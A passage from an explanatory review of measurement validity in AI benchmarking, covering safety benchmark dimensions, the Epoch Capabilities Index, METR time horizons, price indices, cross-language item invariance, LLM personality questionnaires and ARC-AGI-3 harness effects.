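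WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer, and it gives a model a higher score for failing to supply that knowledge. Models with stronger general reasoning therefore got lower scores. A high score that results from ignorance supports the claim that a model cannot help an attacker, but it is poor evidence that the model behaves responsibly.

A single benchmark can also measure more than one dimension. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts followed the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless ones, which check for excessive refusal, followed general reasoning. In HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, scores on ordinary requests, such as one for a phishing email, followed safety, but scores on requests for copyrighted song lyrics followed it much less closely. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also rejects a single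 dimension for HarmBench, but notes that the statistical fit does not show what the additional dimensions are. The wording of the questions can suggest names for them, but other evidence has to confirm those names.

### From benchmarks to real work

Ruan et al. and Kearns both predicted one set of test scores from another. Employers and regulators usually want to know how well an AI system will work in actual use, and there is much less evidence about that. Caban cites a review of 84 papers on AI agents. Of those papers, 83% reported technical performance, 30% included an evaluation centred on the system's users, and 15% did both.

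Caban also describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones. They used retail tasks from τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a customer played by a language model, and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the customer's part. The simulation underestimated real customers' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one agent is better if the developers used different simulators. The agents also served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse than speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation was less accurate for the former group.

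A score can fail to carry over to ordinary use even when the questions stay the same. Evaluators normally send questions to a model through its programming interface (API), whereas most people use a chatbot, which may add instructions and settings. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) bases its conclusion on nine benchmarks, including 237 problems from GSM8K. In medicine, Kearns cites *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 paper also led by Bean, when warning that misplaced estimates of capability can harm patients.

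Caban proposes that losses of validity multiply from task to score. As an illustration, if the tasks keep 70% of the valid signal, the simulated users 80% and the marking 75%, at most $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 42\%$ remains. Correlations do multiply like this along a chain in which each stage adds independent error. The warning is reasonable, but Caban presents the rule as a heuristic and could not estimate the loss from marking in any of the benchmark configurations examined.

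Future studies of real work will also have to account for which systems they include. If a benchmark score correlates at 0.70 with performance at work across all language models, and both are normally distributed, the correlation among the top tenth of models by score is only 0.37. This is because their scores vary much less, while everything else that affects their work varies as before. A company comparing a few leading models may therefore find that the benchmark hardly predicts which one works best, even though it is a good guide to which models are worth trying.

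## What equal differences on a capability scale mean

Most evidence about AI benchmarks compares rankings, which is enough to pick the better of two systems. It doesn't show how much better one system is, or whether AI is improving faster than it was two years ago. Those questions require accurate distances, and a score can put every respondent in the right order while getting the distances badly wrong. For example, the Rasch model that didn't account for guessing kept the order right but shrank a gain of 2 units at the bottom of the scale to about 0.7.

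### Order and distance

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything, as with places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as warming from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as duration in seconds, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

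A monotone rescaling changes the numbers on a scale but keeps their order. The table below shows an imaginary series of AI systems, one a year, each 0.55 units more capable than the last. The third column applies the formula $e^{3.69C - 4.58}$, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses to convert capability, $C$, into the length of software task, in minutes of human work, that a system can handle. The last column gives the expected score on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 3.

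| Year | Capability $C$ | Task length (minutes) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 218 | 96% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 1,657 | 99% |

All three measures rank the systems identically, and each can be calculated from the others with known formulas. Yet capability rises steadily, task length grows more than sevenfold a year, and the benchmark score seems to be levelling off. To say whether progress is speeding up, we need a reason to prefer one of the measures.

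Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI gives us reason to treat equal differences in score as equal differences in capability. A score has to reflect what the test measures, and what the test measures has to reflect the capability people care about. Even if both relationships are loose, the higher scorer is still probably more capable, so scores can be used to rank. Comparing the sizes of differences requires both relationships to be close to exact laws. For instance, we can time a footballer's sprint on a ratio scale, and speed helps in football, but a player who runs 10% faster is not a 10% better footballer.

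### One index from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes a single score for each leading AI system, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks go out of date so quickly that an old system and a new one may never have taken the same test. Ho and colleagues developed the method to get around this, using 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

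where $C_m$ is the capability of system $m$, and $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are the difficulty and slope of benchmark $b$. This is the two-parameter model with a whole benchmark in place of a question.

Systems tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1, system A scores 73% on an easy benchmark, and system B scores 50% on a hard one. A's capability is then 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty, and B's capability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty. A third system was tested on both and scored 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one, and B is 2 units more capable than A, although A and B were not tested on the same benchmark.

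The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI first makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It then shifts and stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two systems. Their scores have no margin of error, because every other system's interval describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's table of leading systems, GPT-4 is at 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1.

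Differences in raw scores would be a poor substitute for these distances. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4. But a system needs about 35 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a 10-point jump is equally "impressive" anywhere on it. The formula supports only the narrower claim that ten points raise the log odds of a system's score by a fixed amount on each benchmark, such as 0.8 on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI, wherever the system starts. An exponential version of the index would lose this property, which is a decent reason to prefer Epoch's spacing. But the property depends on every benchmark having the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position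 and steepness. Lewis doubts this assumption and points out that without it the scores determine only the order of the systems.

Lewis concedes that other curves fit about as well and would mostly change the small gaps, not the broad picture. A more serious problem is that the index measures success on benchmarks, and equal differences in benchmark success need not be equal differences in anything else. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two systems at the top of the index on Epoch's own work tasks, and neither met the group's standard for an employee.

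The choice of benchmarks can also affect the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, including the index, but not on WeirdML. Lewis dates the speed-up to about 2024, when AI companies began to release systems trained to reason step by step and researchers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning. The new tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of the older ones. Lewis suspects that these tests made the index favour the new systems' strengths and so exaggerated their gains, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. The WeirdML result doesn't settle the matter, since Epoch notes that recent training has not focused on tasks set up like WeirdML's and that a year of earlier results may be too little to detect a change.

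### Human time as the unit

METR avoids an arbitrary unit by expressing ability in human working time. Software professionals do each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where it has no usable ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for an AI system's chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

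Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each system. The formula is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time replaces the difficulty. When $t$ equals $h$, the system's chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

A system with a horizon of 2 hours may still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If $\beta$ is 0.6, the system has a 60% chance of completing a one-hour task and still a 30% chance of completing an eight-hour one. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, or about 12 minutes.

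Many users would care more about 99% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are very similar to each other.

The horizons METR measures grow exponentially with release date. In March 2026 the longest was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

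Hours have a true zero, so the horizon is growing exponentially, but this doesn't establish that capability is too. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor Opus 4.6, which has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The upgrade is only 1.3 doublings of the horizon. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

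### Which numbers are stable

The trend is better established than any one system's horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, so the estimate depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's researchers showed this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made the record strictly better, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve and made it reach 50% at a longer task length.

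The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried such uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

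Doubling times are more robust because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect them. However, an error that grows along the scale would distort them. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to faster professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Changing the tasks can stretch the scale in the same way. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the systems had not changed.

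### A curve in place of the straight line

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 by refitting METR's data with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The curve was the same for all systems and could bend but never turn downwards. A second version of their model also gave each task its own difficulty, scattered around the curve, and allowed for similarities between related tasks and between repeated runs.

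The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a professional 20 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 3 minutes. A system therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

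Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend improved predictions for tasks not used in fitting. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They scored the predictions on four measures of accuracy, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. On all 12 combinations, both of their models did better than a straight line with one slope for all systems, a version that METR had found to predict better than its standard one.

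Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems, the uncertainty was too large to show an improvement. The straight and curved models give nearly the same estimates for the strongest systems in the data, so the correction has a larger effect on estimates for systems from the GPT-4 period.

METR's method is one case of what Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring, which means expressing ability in units of some outside quantity. They propose five questions for judging any such scale:

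1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the capability is supposed to cover?
2. Is one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough to describe the results?
3. Does the outside quantity have an objective meaning that is the same for every task and relevant to the construct, and has someone measured it well?
4. Does it predict how difficult the tasks are for AI systems?
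5. Is its relation to difficulty the same all along the scale, so that equal differences between systems mean the same thing?

Nguyen and Fithian assume the answers to the first three questions are yes, though many of METR's critics dispute those answers. Their own analysis covers prediction and comparability. The time humans take predicts difficulty well across METR's tasks as a whole but poorly for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so equal ratios between horizons are not comparable across that range.

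### Ability labelled in minutes

Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each AI system an ability, as in a Rasch model, as well as a time horizon. They rescaled the abilities linearly to match the logarithms of METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The match had an $R^2$ of 0.996 and was visibly closer than the match between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons.

If task difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, a system's ability and the logarithm of its horizon are the same quantity in different units. If the relationship is curved, the analyst estimates the ability and then finds the human time at which the curve reaches the matching difficulty. Using a curve hardly changes the ability estimate, because the estimate uses every task the system attempted and most of the curve is nearly straight, but it does change the conversion into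 minutes.

Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds 1 unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where nearly four doublings add only 0.5 in total. Two systems whose abilities differ by 0.5 could then have horizons of 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere on the scale, the same difference in ability would separate two systems' horizons by a factor of only 1.4.

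METR's plot may therefore show ability on a scale that is only nominally in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian think that nobody should call the estimates time horizons if the true relation is curved, although the estimates may still be valuable as measures of ability. In that case, readers could still use the plot to follow progress, but they could not take "15 minutes" literally. The exponential trend itself is not in dispute, since the models do not use release dates and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge it.

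They also see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. The curve could flatten or steepen again beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks covered, and a model that assumes a straight line would not show this. A horizon measured on a new suite of longer tasks is therefore comparable with the old ones only if difficulty keeps rising with human time at the same rate.

### Where human time predicts little

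Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a poor predictor of how difficult it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian cite two examples. In 2025, Kwa and Cheng applied METR's approach to other kinds of task and found only a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, which they took as a sign that the time horizon was not a sound measure there. In April 2026, Mertens and colleagues found that human time was also a weak predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks. A horizon in hours would mean little in these areas, even if a plain ability scale still described the results well. For robotics, Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a quantity other than human time may be the better choice.

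METR found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it, so a horizon measured on automatically marked tasks may overstate the horizon for ordinary work. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR responded to misinterpretations of the measure with a note on its limitations. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR ranks the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of curve, and treats the measure's meaning as a separate question.

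### The same ranking with a different price trend

Researchers usually check a new capability scale by comparing its ranking with that of an established one. For example, a scale built from *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from many AI agent benchmarks, gives a ranking of 74 systems that correlates at 0.84 with the Epoch index. Comparing rankings doesn't test the distances between scores, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows what can go wrong when someone uses those distances.

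Zhu wanted to know how fast the price of AI services is falling after adjusting for quality. Statistical agencies usually track the price of each product over time. This method misses improvements in language models, because AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model but release better ones at similar prices. Zhu therefore estimated how price depends on capability and tracked the price of a fixed level of capability from month to month.

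The calculation depends on the spacing between capability scores. Suppose model A has a capability of 0 and costs $1, and model B has a capability of 1 and costs $2, so one unit of capability doubles the price. Model C is then released at $2 with a capability of 2. At that rate it should cost $4, so the quality-adjusted price has halved. If C's capability were 1.2 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the expected price would be only $2.30 and the quality-adjusted price would have fallen by 13%.

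Zhu's real scale combines 64 benchmarks, ten of which link older language models to newer ones. Six of the ten behaved differently for models released in different years, even after Zhu allowed for overall capability. Contamination would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too. When Zhu removed the six and refitted the scale, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.998, but in the first version of the paper the price index still moved by 0.49 log points a year.

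A revised version gives three answers, depending on how the calculation treats errors in the capability estimates:

| Treatment of the capability estimates | Yearly fall, all ten links | Yearly fall, six removed | Shift, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |
| Imprecise estimates pulled towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
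| Random draws from the plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |

The figures are in log points, so a fall of 0.89 is a 59% drop in price each year and a fall of 0.38 is a 32% drop. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed how many standard deviations the language models on sale had improved by. But it roughly halved the estimated price of each standard deviation of capability, from 1.00 to 0.48 log points, when Zhu treated the estimates as exact.

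Zhu had registered random draws in advance as the method, and with them the shift could be zero. Zhu points out that this method weakens the estimated link between capability and price, because the draws don't use prices. No one knows which treatment is right for these data. The direction of the trend is more certain than its size, since all six central estimates show a much faster fall than the 0.07 log points a year, or 7%, that the agencies' method records.

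## Whether one test measures the same thing in different respondents

Some of the benchmarks in Zhu's price study behaved differently for language models from different years. The same score on such a benchmark means something slightly different for an old model than for a new one. Psychologists have long worried about the same problem when giving one test to people of different ages or nationalities.

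A test has measurement invariance if respondents with equal standing on the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever group they belong to. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write a simplified form of the condition as

$$F(x \mid w, v) = F(x \mid w)$$

where $F$ is the probability of a score of $x$ or less, $w$ is the respondent's standing on the construct and $v$ is the group. Once we know $w$, the group tells us nothing more about the score. The groups can still differ in the construct itself. A mathematics test can be invariant even if engineers do much better on it than poets.

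### What has to be equal

In the linear factor model, $X_j = d_j + a_j\theta + E_j$, groups can differ in several ways, and psychologists usually check them in order:

| Level of invariance | What is equal in every group | What we can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which latent variables | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings $a_j$ | How much respondents change, and how strongly the construct goes with other things |
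| Scalar | Also the intercepts $d_j$ | Group averages, and individuals from different groups |
| Uniqueness | Also the variances of the noise $E_j$ | How widely the scores spread in each group |

Suppose that the average score on each of the seven items of the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire is $1.0 + 0.5\theta$ in one country and $1.4 + 0.5\theta$ in another, where $\theta$ is anxiety and people in the second country tick higher boxes for the same symptoms. The loadings (the coefficients on $\theta$) are equal, so a treatment that lowers anxiety by one unit lowers the total by 3.5 points in both countries, and doctors can compare its effects. But equally anxious patients in the two countries differ by 2.8 points, so anyone who compares the national averages will think the second country is more anxious. If the loading in the second country were 0.25, the treatment effects would not be comparable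 either, because the same improvement would lower the total there by only 1.75 points.

### When an item is harder for one group

When items are scored right or wrong, psychologists look for differential item functioning (DIF), where respondents of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. If a Rasch item has a difficulty of 0 for one group and 0.8 for the other, a respondent with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly in the first group and a 31% chance in the second.

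One such item in a test of 20 lowers the second group's average score by about 0.2 marks, which hardly matters. Ten of them lower it by 1.9 marks. If five items favour each group, the total score is nearly fair, but an adaptive test would be unfair if it happened to select only the five that favour one group.

Comparing raw success rates won't find these items, since the second group may simply be less able. A common procedure is to estimate the difficulties separately in each group, setting the group's average ability to 0 each time, and then line up the two scales. Here are invented results for five items:

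| Item | Difficulty in group A | Difficulty in group B | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The analyst picks some items as anchors and assumes they are equally hard for both groups. With items 1 and 2 as anchors, group B is 0.3 units less able on average, and item 3 is 0.8 units harder for group B than for group A. With item 3 as the anchor, group B is 1.1 units less able on average, and the other four items are each 0.8 units easier for group B than for group A. Both descriptions imply the same answers. Most people would prefer the first because only one item differs in difficulty between the groups, but that is a judgement about what is likely. If something made every item harder for group B by the same amount, the analyst would find lower ability in group B and no DIF.

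### One benchmark in several languages

Developers often translate an English benchmark and treat the result as the same test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, checked this with 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from a version of MMLU in seven languages. They fitted item response models separately for each language and correlated the items' ranks between languages:

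| Item parameter | Average rank correlation, MGSM | Average rank correlation, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (Rasch model) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Guessing (3PL) | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination (2PL and 3PL) | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that difficulty transfers reliably, which seems generous for an average correlation of 0.5. The correlations range from 0.72 between German and Russian to 0.19 between French and Telugu. The guessing figure for MGSM probably means little, because guessing rarely gives the right answer to an open-ended mathematics problem. Noise in the estimates lowers all these correlations, but when Dhar and colleagues refitted the 2PL and 3PL on separate halves of the language models, the parameters agreed strongly within each language.

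The result for discrimination matters most for adaptive testing. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so an evaluator who calibrates a benchmark in English and reuses the parameters in Swahili may choose the wrong questions. In a similar test, Dhar and colleagues selected the most informative half of the questions in one language and checked how well accuracy on that half reproduced the full ranking of models in another. On MMLU, the rank correlation for models left out of the fitting was 0.88 with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the 2PL and 0.73 with the 3PL. On MGSM, it was about 0.95 or 0.96 with all three. Rankings of models can therefore stay similar even when item parameters vary a good deal between languages.

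They also looked for differential item functioning, with English as the reference. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. They then measured how far each remaining item had shifted and tested whether the shift was larger than chance would explain. On average, they flagged 48.3% of the tested items on MGSM and 31.8% on MMLU. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%.

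These percentages exclude the anchors, which the method assumes to be sound. With the anchors included in the total, about 36% of MGSM items and 24% of MMLU items were flagged. The anchors also came from the same data as the test, and an item's difficulty can change even if its rank is stable. If the Swahili translation made every question clumsier, the effect would be mistaken for weaker Swahili in the models. The flags can still help translators decide which questions to check first. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may have trouble with different questions.

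### Exam questions for pupils and for machines

Questions that are hard for people may not be hard for a language model. To put a model on the same ability scale as pupils, an evaluator has to assume that each question is equally difficult for both.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which item difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human difficulties. The typical error was 1.90, although the difficulties ran only from −2 to 2. If they were spread evenly over that range, guessing 0 for every item would have given an error of about 1.15. The estimates therefore put the items in much the same order as the human data but did not reproduce their positions on the scale.

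Zhou and colleagues wanted to use language models in place of pupils to calibrate new exams. They used 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 middle-school pupils had answered. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, to predict a typical pupil's answers, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual difficulties was only 0.24, and the error was 6.31. They then specified which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each simulated pupil had mastered. When they assigned these skills at random, the correlation rose to 0.86 and the error fell to 1.30.

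Matching the mix of skills to the real pupils improved the correlation and the error again, both to 0.90. But this step used the same 536 pupils' answers, so it can't show how well the method works when no pupil has taken the exam. The error is also still larger than the DIF in the example above.

### Do language models have personalities?

Personality questionnaires are the most disputed case. Most of them measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave two such questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, to 18 language models. To vary the answers, they told each model to respond as 50 different people, each described in a short biography, and worded the questions in 25 ways, which produced 1,250 sets of answers per model.

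They required the two questionnaires to correlate at 0.60 or more on the same trait, and this correlation to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average:

| Language model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
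| Llama 2 70B (not trained to follow instructions) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Serapio-García and colleagues concluded that personality scores are reliable and valid for some language models under specific prompts. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, was at least 0.95 for every trait in Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o. Scores also correlated in the expected directions with measures of aggression, mood, values and creativity.

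Much of this evidence compares the same model's answers to different questionnaires under the same biographies. Campbell and Fiske would have called the questionnaires very similar methods. Better evidence comes from a later experiment, in which prompts asking for a certain personality also changed the social media posts the models wrote.

Sühr and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first gave the models a 50-item questionnaire without biographies and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people. The models tended to agree with opposite statements, such as that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. On the measure of this tendency, people average about 0 and a respondent who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than that of 89% of people,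 which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Sühr and colleagues used 100 biographies with a second questionnaire, which had 60 items, and tested whether the models' answers fell into the five groups found in people. None of the models showed this pattern. When each trait was split into three narrower ones, the comparative fit index was 0.90 for people and 0.50 to 0.55 for GPT-4; the usual standard is 0.95. Alpha was still 0.90 or more for GPT-4, but Sühr and colleagues argue that it can't be interpreted as reliability when the factor model fits so badly. Because the answers had failed the first level of invariance, the researchers did not compare loadings or intercepts.

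The human data are also a weak basis for comparison here. When the statistical model had a single factor for each trait, the fit index was 0.79 for people and almost the same for GPT-4, at 0.74 to 0.78. A hundred sets of answers is also a small sample for a model with 60 items. A stronger sign of a difference appeared when the statistical model included a general tendency to agree. The human data then fitted well, or nearly so, but the software could not find a solution for the language models.

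Serapio-García and colleagues decided against a conventional factor analysis. They said they were not building a new test, and they thought the factor structure did not need checking if the other evidence was good. They also said that their 1,250 sets of answers reused the same 50 biographies, so the variation was not random enough. But alpha and the correlations between questionnaires are calculated from the same variation, so this objection counts against those results too. They did run an exploratory analysis, in which over 72% of the items belonged to the expected factor for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and under 45% for some weaker models.

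Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, dropped the biographies and treated each of 56 language models as one respondent. Their analysis uses the fact that some items, such as "I worry about things", are forward-keyed, so that agreeing means more of the trait, while others, such as "I keep my cool", are reverse-keyed. If $F$ and $R$ are a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item on a scale from 1 to 5, then

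$$\text{trait} = 3 + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - 3$$

Someone who averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. Someone who averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. On a questionnaire with only forward items, both people would score 4.

A trait moves $F$ and $R$ in opposite directions and a bias moves them together, so their correlation $\rho$ shows whether the trait or the bias varies more. Bias accounts for a share $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the variation. For neuroticism, $\rho$ was −0.82 among 20,993 people, a bias share of 9%, and 0.68 among the language models, a share of 84%. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

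Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk-taking, including gambling tasks. Across all 29 measures, the more evenly a test was balanced between forward and reverse items, the less consistent the models' answers looked, with a correlation of −0.95. Alpha reached 0.96 on tests with few or no reverse items and fell below zero on some balanced ones. The ten proprietary models had about half as much bias as the open ones, but still more than the average person.

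This does not refute Serapio-García and colleagues as directly as it seems to. Their 300-item questionnaire is one that Meyer and colleagues also used, and its items are nearly balanced. A plain tendency to agree would have lowered alpha there, so the high values must have come from something in the biographies that the models picked up. The two studies also compare different things. One asks whether a single model can play many characters that a questionnaire tells apart, and for the better models it apparently can. The other asks whether the questionnaire tells the models themselves apart, and mostly it does not. "GPT-5.4 is more neurotic than Claude" is a claim of the second kind. (The bias share describes differences between models, so it would also be high if all of them had much the same disposition.)

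Stable answers do not show that a test measures the same thing in different respondents. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that repeated questionnaires contain stable information about which model is answering, though a model is harder to recognise across languages than within one. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, especially within one questionnaire. A profile could therefore identify a model reliably even if it largely reflects how the model tends to use rating scales.

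### The same model under different conditions

In the definition of invariance, $v$ can also stand for the conditions of the test. Eckstein and colleagues found that learning rates changed with the task, so these conditions shouldn't be ignored. For AI systems, an important condition is the scaffold, or harness, around the model, which determines what the model can remember.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize runs the benchmark, and its *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. The model needed an adapted setup to reach that score (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), and it scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

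The dispute over these setups began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, which threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of a long history. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of cutting the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

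ARC Prize now tests models both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes of its own choosing. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
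|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning changes scores by up to 45 points in the standard setup but hardly at all in the adapted one, perhaps only because scores there are already so close to 100%.

The adapted score is the relevant one for a company that plans to use Astra through OpenAI's own products, since OpenAI deploys its models with these settings, though OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the higher score. The standard score compares models under identical conditions, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended it as the fairer comparison for that reason. But identical conditions may not be equally hard for every respondent. A harness that discards reasoning hurts a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than it hurts one that takes good notes. Whether this is unfair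 depends on the construct. Note-taking is part of the test if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model learns a new game, including what it writes down, but poor notes are a nuisance factor if memory is supposed to be taken for granted.

The adapted setup is closer to the human testers' conditions in one respect, because human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize also tried a third setup, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

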